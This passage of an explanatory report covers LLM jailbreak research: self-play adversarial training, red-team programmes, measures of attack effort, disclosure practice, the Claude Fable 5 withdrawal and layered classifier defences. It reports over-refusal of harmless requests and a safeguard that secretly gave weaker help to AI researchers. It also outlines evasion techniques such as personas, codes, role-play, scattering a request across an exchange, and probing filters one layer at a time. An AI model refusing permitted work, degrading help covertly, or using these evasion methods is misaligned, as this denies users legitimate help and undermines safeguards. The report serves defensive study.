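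The choice of reward also determines what the attacker learns. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that directly opposed rewards make the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish. Under the scoring above, gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt earns the defender 0 instead of 2. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. It also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and a judge that compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one.

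Another shortcut is to rewrite a request until it is harmless. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1, one for getting past the defender and one for fulfilling the original intent. A rewrite that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09, whereas averaging would give it 0.5.

### When the attacker settles on a few tricks

Rewarding an attacker only for success does little to encourage varied methods. Several of these studies use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with others in the same group. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attacks on a request succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training makes the trick used in those four more common. Once all 16 succeed with the same trick, every advantage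 is zero and training does not encourage the attacker to try another.

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because the defender kept learning to block the most common tactics.

Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't always prevent this narrowing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker still settled on a few framings, and the defender then struggled against a well-known family of handwritten persona jailbreaks. Standard methods for keeping token choices varied didn't help, because the attacker can word the same trick in many ways.

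Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with other models. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of eight attacks on the same request. After 12 rounds, this distance had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 times the untrained attacker's in all three runs, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the attacks became more varied at first, so a short experiment could have suggested the opposite. Tava tested only one reward scheme, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing is due to the reward.

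*Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead of new wording. A dictionary of skills like the one by Dabas and colleagues could be used to measure how new a strategy is, with a bonus for skills the attacker has rarely used.

OpenAI instead varied the defenders. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection. In early runs with one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to find each one's weaknesses. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others. Less transfer is a good sign here, because the defenders would have learned much less from a single trick that beat all nine.

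### How well self-play works

The table shows attack success rates (%) on Qwen2.5-7B. Wen et al. and Paulus et al. each compared their own method with Self-RedTeam.

| Study | Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
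| Wen and colleagues | Multi-turn | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
| Paulus and colleagues | GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Paulus and colleagues | PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Paulus and colleagues | TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |

These tests are adaptive in that each attack searched afresh against the trained model, and none of the defenders had trained on these attacks. But GCG, PAIR and TAP all date from 2023, and PAIR and TAP rewrite requests in ordinary language, much as the attackers in training do. The multi-turn attack is less like the training, and the gains against it are small. That test is also demanding, because a request counts as broken if any of ten strategies works.

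It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the attacker's learning. In AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, attacks from a set of adversarial prompts called WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time when the attacker was kept fixed during training and 8.5% when it learned. Other choices mattered more. Generating the training examples with the latest weights, instead of a moving average of recent ones, raised the rate to 49.5%. Wen and colleagues found the reverse on the same benchmark, with 12.7% for a fixed attacker and 19.8% for a learning one. Their attacker may have had less to gain from learning because it had already studied 20 rewriting strategies, while the one in AdvGame had learned only the required format.

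Wen and colleagues also found that their attacker combined strategies in ways its initial examples didn't, such as using a persona with a translation. This fits the recombination hypothesis, although an attacker that starts with 20 strategies is likely to reuse them.

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a defender through self-play against an attacker that was given no strategies. After one cycle of attack and defence, the average StrongREJECT score fell by 43% across five kinds of attack that the defender hadn't trained on. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family of attacks didn't generalise this way. Gains were only 20 to 28% against PAIR, which reacts to refusals. Self-play covered more framings in English but not other languages, and on one of two test sets the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

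OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and kept more of the test material out of training than the academic studies did. It trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half, and it excluded some datasets and all of agentic coding from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in one. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in an unfamiliar setting, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, even without the other safeguards of a real product. That test was adaptive, but GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used in training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a 2025 collection that people had written against older models. These results are for prompt injection and may not carry over to jailbreaks.

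### The cost in harmless requests

None of these studies compares DAT with self-play on the same model, and their attack success rates come from different tests. Their effects on harmless requests are easier to compare, because each study also tested the original model. With DAT, the share of XSTest requests that the model answered fell by about 20 percentage points on Llama-3-8B and 28 on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 94.0% to 94.5% with MAGIC and fell from 82.4% to 81.2% with AdvGame.

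The training data probably explains much of this difference. In MAGIC and AdvGame, the attacker also disguises harmless requests as harmful ones, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. DAT's retain set consists of ordinary conversations, which rarely sound dangerous. Wen and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. They trained one defender against a fixed attacker and another only on plain harmful requests, with no attacker. The two were equally hard to break on WildJailbreak, but the first answered 91.6% of harmless requests in adversarial wording, while the second answered only 49.6%.

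Self-play can still make a model refuse more harmless requests. After AdvGame training, the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although its XSTest score rose. A model trained with CHASE refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it became more likely to refuse harmless fiction and role-play, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.4 to 5.5. CHASE's attacker had relied heavily on fictional framings, while its harmless training examples were ordinary instructions. Developers who train on a wider range of attacks may therefore need to add harmless requests in the same styles as those attacks.

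## How do red teams look for universal jailbreaks, and what happens to what they find?

Academic studies mostly run published attacks on small open models, so someone has to test commercial systems for universal jailbreaks directly. Red teams do this by attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers then use the results to repair the system, often by training the model or its safety classifiers on the new attack.

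### Who does the searching

Developers start with their own staff. In-house experts know how the safeguards work and can attack a model long before its release, so they can find weaknesses that an outsider would find only by luck. But they may share the blind spots of the colleagues who built the defence. The choice of attacker can matter a lot. For example, Ziegler and colleagues found worse failures in their own classifier than their hired contractors did.

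Some companies also pay outsiders who find a universal jailbreak. They can define "universal" by fixing a set of forbidden questions in advance. In the bounty programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, participants had to get detailed answers to ten such questions with a single technique. This test is clear but strict. If a technique has an independent 90% chance of getting each answer, it gets all ten on a first pass only 35% of the time (0.9^10). With an all-or-nothing prize, techniques that would still be very useful to an attacker can therefore go unrewarded.

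Bounties also miss people who won't take part on the terms offered. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings to be graded against criteria they can't see. When OpenAI announced a bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to these conditions. One said the work suited their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask.

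Public competitions attract far more people. The testing company Gray Swan has held 19 since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. Participants don't know which models they are attacking. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in the November 2026 competition and produced 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything, but they averaged 133 breaks each, which is consistent with people reusing a technique once they find one that works. Competitions are good at collecting many different ideas. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran one with Gray Swan for AI agents and counts 62,000 vulnerabilities from it. But a break may be a single bad answer, so these totals don't show how many universal jailbreaks people found.

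Government institutes can test models from several developers before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's red team attacked a model that had refused a dangerous request. The team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the model eventually gave detailed instructions for making a lethal mixture. The team's results are probably the best public evidence on how well frontier models resist skilled attackers, but outsiders can't check most of the details because publishing them would help attackers.

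Automated attackers can try more prompts than people can and adapt to each model. What they find depends heavily on what they are rewarded for. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out that most automated attackers learn from a classifier that detects offensive or criminal content. An attacker trained this way might learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other kinds of content. Such classifiers also have few training examples of newer problems, such as malware or data theft by an AI agent.

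Their alternative is to give the attacker a goal in plain language. A large model turns the goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a list of criteria for judging the answer. A smaller model then learns to write attacks by reinforcement learning. It gets a low reward for output that contains no usable attack, a slightly higher one for an attack that fails and a high one for an attack that succeeds. After this training, Qwen3-8B was better at writing attacks even for goals it hadn't trained on, and the researchers checked those results with separate detectors. Someone still has to think of the goal, so the method doesn't help with kinds of harm nobody has thought to test for.

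### What "none found" is worth

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. This was a first for the company, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

A simple model helps to interpret this result. If red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, and the finds are independent, the probability of finding none in N hours is

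e^(−λN)

With N at 1,700, this probability is 5% when λ is 3/1,700, or one jailbreak every 567 hours. The result therefore rules out only higher rates, at the usual 95% level. If the true rate were one in 567 hours, we would expect a thousand people spending ten hours each on the system to find about 18 jailbreaks.

This calculation also assumes that later attackers search in the same way and with the same skill, which is rarely true for long. In February 2026, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that can refine prompts against a closed system using only the responses any customer can see. CNAS describes it as the strongest method of jailbreaking closed models and says it made universal jailbreaks easier to find. Searching for longer with older methods could not have measured a system's resistance to this attack.

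One team can also fail to find a jailbreak where another succeeds. FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol for its leaderboard. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card. The two teams used different methods and probably tested different versions, since OpenAI had fixed the reported weaknesses before release. FAR.AI's result is still good evidence that the released model resists the particular attacks FAR.AI tried.

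Hours are also a poor measure of effort, because an hour from an expert who has already broken three similar systems is worth far more than an hour from a beginner, and neither is comparable to an hour of automated search. A report that no one found a universal jailbreak is much more informative if it also describes who searched, what access they had and whether the same people could break other systems.

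### Time, money and tries

Many red teams measure how much effort it takes to break a system, because almost every system fails eventually and recording only whether it broke can't distinguish a good defence from a bad one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, reports that the team broke every frontier model it tested, although developers' work on safeguards had made some much harder to break.

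UK AISI measures a model's resistance by how long its team takes to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. In April 2026, the team found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, cited by CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. These times suggest progress, especially because the attackers' tools improved over the same period, though six hours is not long for a well-funded attacker.

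FAR.AI measures effort in money, which makes human work easier to compare with computing. Gray Swan instead estimates the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's newest reports, from November 2026, give these figures for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical, chance of a break per attempt | Biological, chance of a break per attempt |
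| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If the attempts were independent and equally good, 50 of them would have about a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and about a 95% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts are not independent or equally good, so these figures only illustrate why a low success rate per attempt isn't enough. Companies can also suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and when an attacker gets only a few tries, the difference between a 1.4% and a 5.7% success rate per attempt matters a great deal.

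In the November competition, where participants wrote their own attacks, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The average across all models was 2.8%, but this includes attempts by the three-quarters of participants who never succeeded, so the rate for a skilled attacker was probably much higher.

### Counting the computation

*Risk Under Pressure*, from June 2026, measures the effort an attack takes in arithmetic operations. The researchers run an attack for up to ten steps on each request and stop as soon as it succeeds. For each number of steps, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used per request. They read off the average computation at which that share reaches half.

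Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes roughly 2NL operations. An attack's total includes the target, any model that rewrites prompts, and the judge. By this count, one GCG step takes far more compute than one step of the other attacks, because it tests 128 candidate prompts.

The table shows how three attacks performed on HarmBench. "Templates" are eight fixed ways to disguise a request, chosen at random. The first number is the computation needed to break half the requests, in trillions of operations, and the second is the percentage broken after ten steps. "Never" means the attack didn't break half the requests within ten steps.

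| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59 / 100 | 11 / 100 | 9 / 100 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | never / 31 | never / 42 | 52 / 50 |
| After preference training | 521 / 52 | 80 / 75 | 41 / 67 |
| After reinforcement learning (final version) | 504 / 54 | 72 / 79 | 26 / 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | never / 36 | 31 / 98 | 21 / 86 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189 / 67 | 45 / 75 | 25 / 83 |

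Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage of fine-tuning, and the later stages made it easier to attack. A developer who tested only an intermediate version would have overestimated the security of the released one. The last two rows are more relevant to adversarial training, because Qwen3-4B's safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language. After this training, PAIR, which writes such prompts, needed more resources and succeeded less often, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between GCG's strings of tokens and the prompts used in training. That explains why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

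The protection also varied between kinds of harm. Using templates to jailbreak the safety-trained Qwen model on half of the requests took about five times as much effort for harassment, which it resisted best, as for cybercrime. An average over all categories would hide this difference, and weak protection is more worrying for cybercrime than for harassment.

GCG got only ten steps, compared with an average of 313 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so "never" could easily change with more steps. The absolute compute figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula. One call to its judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that processes about 2,000 tokens, should take around 32 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals in the table. Even the break that used the most compute in the table would take only seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor at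 full speed, since one can do hundreds of trillions of operations a second. The approach will be more useful when applied to frontier models, where a break might take enough compute to deter an attacker.

### Scoring refusals and helpfulness together

A model that refused everything would do well on all these measures of effort. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which a company that compares AI models launched on 1 December 2026, therefore scores models on both harmful requests and harmless ones of the same kind. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The launch version covers 56 models and combines five sets of tests. One of them, which the company wrote itself, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests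 when common jailbreak techniques are used.

The choice of weight matters. If refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of an ordinary average and answering harmless ones for one-third, a model that refused everything would still score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92.

The index tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without any safety classifiers, because someone who downloads the weights can leave those out. This matches what an attacker would face, but it can't show whether a closed model scores well because of its training or because of other safeguards. The current version also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and fairly simple attack techniques, so a high score doesn't mean that a model would resist an expert looking for a universal jailbreak.

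The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures how much less safely a system behaves under attack than it does normally. MLCommons calls this drop the "resilience gap" and found one in all 39 models it tested. A model that behaves badly even without an attack could have a very small gap, so the gap is only useful alongside the ordinary safety rating.

### From a report to a repair

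Developers can only repair a weakness they know about, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that reporting one to the right people is often difficult. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has contacts at many developers because FAR.AI tests their models. He says that even so, the companies dispute how severe a finding is and decide for themselves when to act.

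Current non-disclosure agreements cause a further problem with universal jailbreaks. The same technique often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who reports it to one company may not be free to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers tell governments and other affected developers at once, and publish a general account after a repair or a set period. They look for jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in this change, but software companies have worked with similar rules for decades.

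Once a developer has confirmed a report, it has to block the technique, not just the exact prompts in the report. Peng and colleagues tested a quick way to do this in *Rapid Response* (2024). A language model takes one or a few examples of a new attack and writes many similar ones, and the developer fine-tunes a safety classifier to recognise prompts like these. This is much like adversarial training, except that it changes a small classifier instead of the main model.

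Given one example of each kind of attack, the best method tested cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For a separate set of attacks that differed from the examples, the factor was more than 15. An attack that had worked on 48% of requests, for instance, would work on less than 0.2% after the first reduction and less than 3.2% after the second. The protection extended to less familiar attacks but was much weaker against them. These attacks were also not designed to beat the updated classifier, and an attacker who sees that a technique has stopped working can start searching again.

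Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and so don't suit a reporting programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who reply that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Both views can be right, since a developer may be able to block each new technique within days and still need years to remove the weakness that makes new ones possible.

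A rapid response also depends on the developer noticing the attack and acting on it. Otherwise, even an old public jailbreak can keep working, as one did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* reports that attackers with little skill got past that model's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a frontier model began with a dispute over whether the finding was serious. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations working on cyber defence.

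Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The officials came to see the bypass as a threat to national security. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

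Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do so without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., Anthropic received a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

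Anthropic later said that the Amazon researchers' prompts had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore considered the bypass minor, since the prompts had obtained only routine defensive work inside the classifiers' safety margin.

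Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

The administration was worried about the model's abilities as well as the examples in the report. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would not have been needed if the company had fixed the weakness or paused access instead of dismissing the weakness as isolated.

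The disagreement is partly about what a few examples can show. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but by itself it can't show that the same technique would have failed on harder tasks that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do. The government has published no evidence that the technique unlocked any such ability. Anthropic's view also had little outside scrutiny at first because, according to CNAS, the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

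Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

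The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic believed that the blocked behaviour was mostly harmless anyway, so the gain in security was fairly small, but it accepted the extra false alarms under strong pressure from the government. The figure of over 99% applies only to the one technique in the report. Samvelyan and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their model on familiar attacks, before a new search found many more.

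### Claims since then

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that experts were still looking. That can be true despite the jailbreak that UK AISI had extended to agents, if that jailbreak unlocked only some of the behaviours the safeguards are meant to block. According to CNAS's summary, the model card doesn't describe the jailbreak as universal.

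In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. They also cited research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up. The count depends on how different two combinations must be to count as separate jailbreaks, but it suggests that blocking them individually would take a long time.

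The jailbreaks that UK AISI found before the launch of GPT-5.6 were particularly serious. They worked throughout long tasks in which the model used tools to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Unlike many other jailbreaks, they also didn't seem to reduce the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI replied that it had reproduced the reported attacks and taken measures against them before release. UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

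Outsiders have trouble judging whether a reported universal jailbreak works and whether the developer has fixed it. A researcher can't safely publish a working one as proof, and developers rarely publish enough detail to show whether a fix covers close variants. Tests by an independent group before and after the fix, with a new search for jailbreaks each time, would be better evidence than either side's statement.

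### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The Fable 5 dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic began to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only cyber misuse and rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
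- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

In the more detailed draft that followed in July, Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 for findings of no practical concern to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the score underestimates the danger, for example when a jailbreak reveals a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or when no quick repair is possible.

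A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, this would apply to the outputs in Amazon's report, since other models could produce them all. Universality alone doesn't make a jailbreak serious on this scale, because a technique that gets a weak model to answer every forbidden request may give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

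The grade can also change while the model and the jailbreak stay the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high grade. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The grades therefore make sense for deciding what to repair first, but a developer can't use them to track whether its safeguards are improving.

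CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria for assessing jailbreaks in June. Three are similar to Anthropic's. Universality resembles breadth, the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks resembles capability gain, and how many people can obtain it resembles discoverability. The fourth is depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. An attacker can get much more done with a jailbreak that works throughout a long task than with one that gets a single answer. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, although it was important for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

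By November, the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum's proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to the first three of Anthropic's criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws.

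With a common scale, two people who grade the same jailbreak differently can see which criterion they disagree on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but they note that developers still grade reports about their own products and look better when the grades are low. They want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, inform every affected company and publish how long repairs take. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a first tool for this. It sends reports of AI flaws to the centre that has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988, but it will only work if the AI companies choose to respond.

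## Why use several layers of defence?

Red teams still break nearly every model they test, so the developers of the best-protected systems combine trained refusals with other defences. In this approach, called defence in depth, each defence is imperfect but an attacker has to get past all of them. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which let an attack through only where the holes in every slice line up.

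### How much a second layer helps

Suppose a model's trained refusals miss 10% of attacks, and a safety classifier around the model also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%.

In practice, errors tend to coincide. If each layer misses a share p of attacks and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that gets past both is

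p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the probability that an attack gets past both layers is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Adding the classifier then cuts successful attacks by 45%, instead of the 90% it would if the two layers failed independently.

A few shared weaknesses are enough to produce a correlation this high. Suppose 5% of attacks always get past both layers, and each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of all attacks, but about 5.3% of all attacks get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Nearly all the successful attacks come from the shared 5%, so a third layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

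These percentages are also for attacks sampled at random. Out of 1,000 techniques, about 10 would get past two independent layers and 55 would get past the correlated ones. An attacker needs only one that works on most requests, so extra layers make a universal jailbreak harder to find but can't rule one out.

### Why layers fail together

Layers trained on the same data probably have the same gaps. If a developer uses examples from one language model to train both the refusals and the classifier, any phrasing that model never produced will be missing from the training data for both.

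Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same information. If an attacker disguises the topic of a request and gets the model to disguise its answer too, filters on the request and the answer may both miss the harm. But the model has to work out what the request means to answer it, so a layer that uses the model's activations or chain of thought can pick up signs of harm that don't appear in the visible text. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report on its tests of commercial models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues recommend monitoring both for this reason.

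Even independent layers offer much less protection if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. Suppose one wording in 100 gets past the model's refusals, one answer format in 100 gets past the output filter, and the attacker can combine any wording with any format. An attacker who doesn't know which layer blocked each attempt needs about 10,000 tries on average. If the system reveals which layer it was, the attacker can find a wording in about 100 tries, keep it, and find a format in about 100 more. In 2025, an attack that worked through a set of filters layer by layer succeeded on 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios in a test where conventional attacks had never succeeded.

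Hiding the feedback makes this harder, but honest users don't get the feedback either. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, the system secretly gave less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible within days. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users now see when the system sends a request to a weaker model, and developers using the programming interface get a reason for each refusal.

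Anthropic tries to make probing more expensive. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The charge applies only to blocks by the classifiers with the fewest false alarms, including the one for biology.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

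Anthropic's main added layer is a set of classifiers trained from a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, recipes for mustard are fine, but recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data as follows:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every allowed and forbidden category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
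2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
3. A model that has descriptions of known techniques writes further attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
4. The developers add a collection of ordinary requests written by contractors, to limit false alarms.

When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules, generate new data and retrain the classifiers without touching the main model.

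The first version used two classifiers. One checked the request, and had also learned to block attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it. At each token, it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Its training loss was

λ · L_text + Σ L_harm(T′)

where L_harm(T′) penalises a wrong estimate after T′ tokens and the sum runs over every position in the answer. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It serves as regularisation, and λ sets its weight.

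In the first trial, the bounty programme with ten forbidden questions, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six under a stricter standard that required similar detail. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. The trial also exposed an implementation error in the software around the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

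Anthropic then tested a more practical version on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own refusals. The company had chosen many of them because they worked well on language models, so the test probably makes trained refusals look weaker than they usually are. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

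In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get its system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one obtained all eight answers in the first five days. By the end of the week, 339 people had spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying, and four of them had succeeded. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. Successful participants' methods included codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words.

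The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers on what it found. But the result shows that finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of the earlier trial didn't mean a similar system had none.

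### Classifying whole exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade both the input and output classifiers. They could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material, so that the input classifier missed it, and have the model answer in substitute terms, so that the output classifier missed the answer. Neither classifier had enough of the conversation to link the request to the answer.

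The remedy was an exchange classifier, which assesses the request and the answer together as the model writes. It used 50% more compute than the two older classifiers combined. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first screened all traffic with a classifier that needed less compute, which passed about 10% of it on to the exchange classifier. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening.

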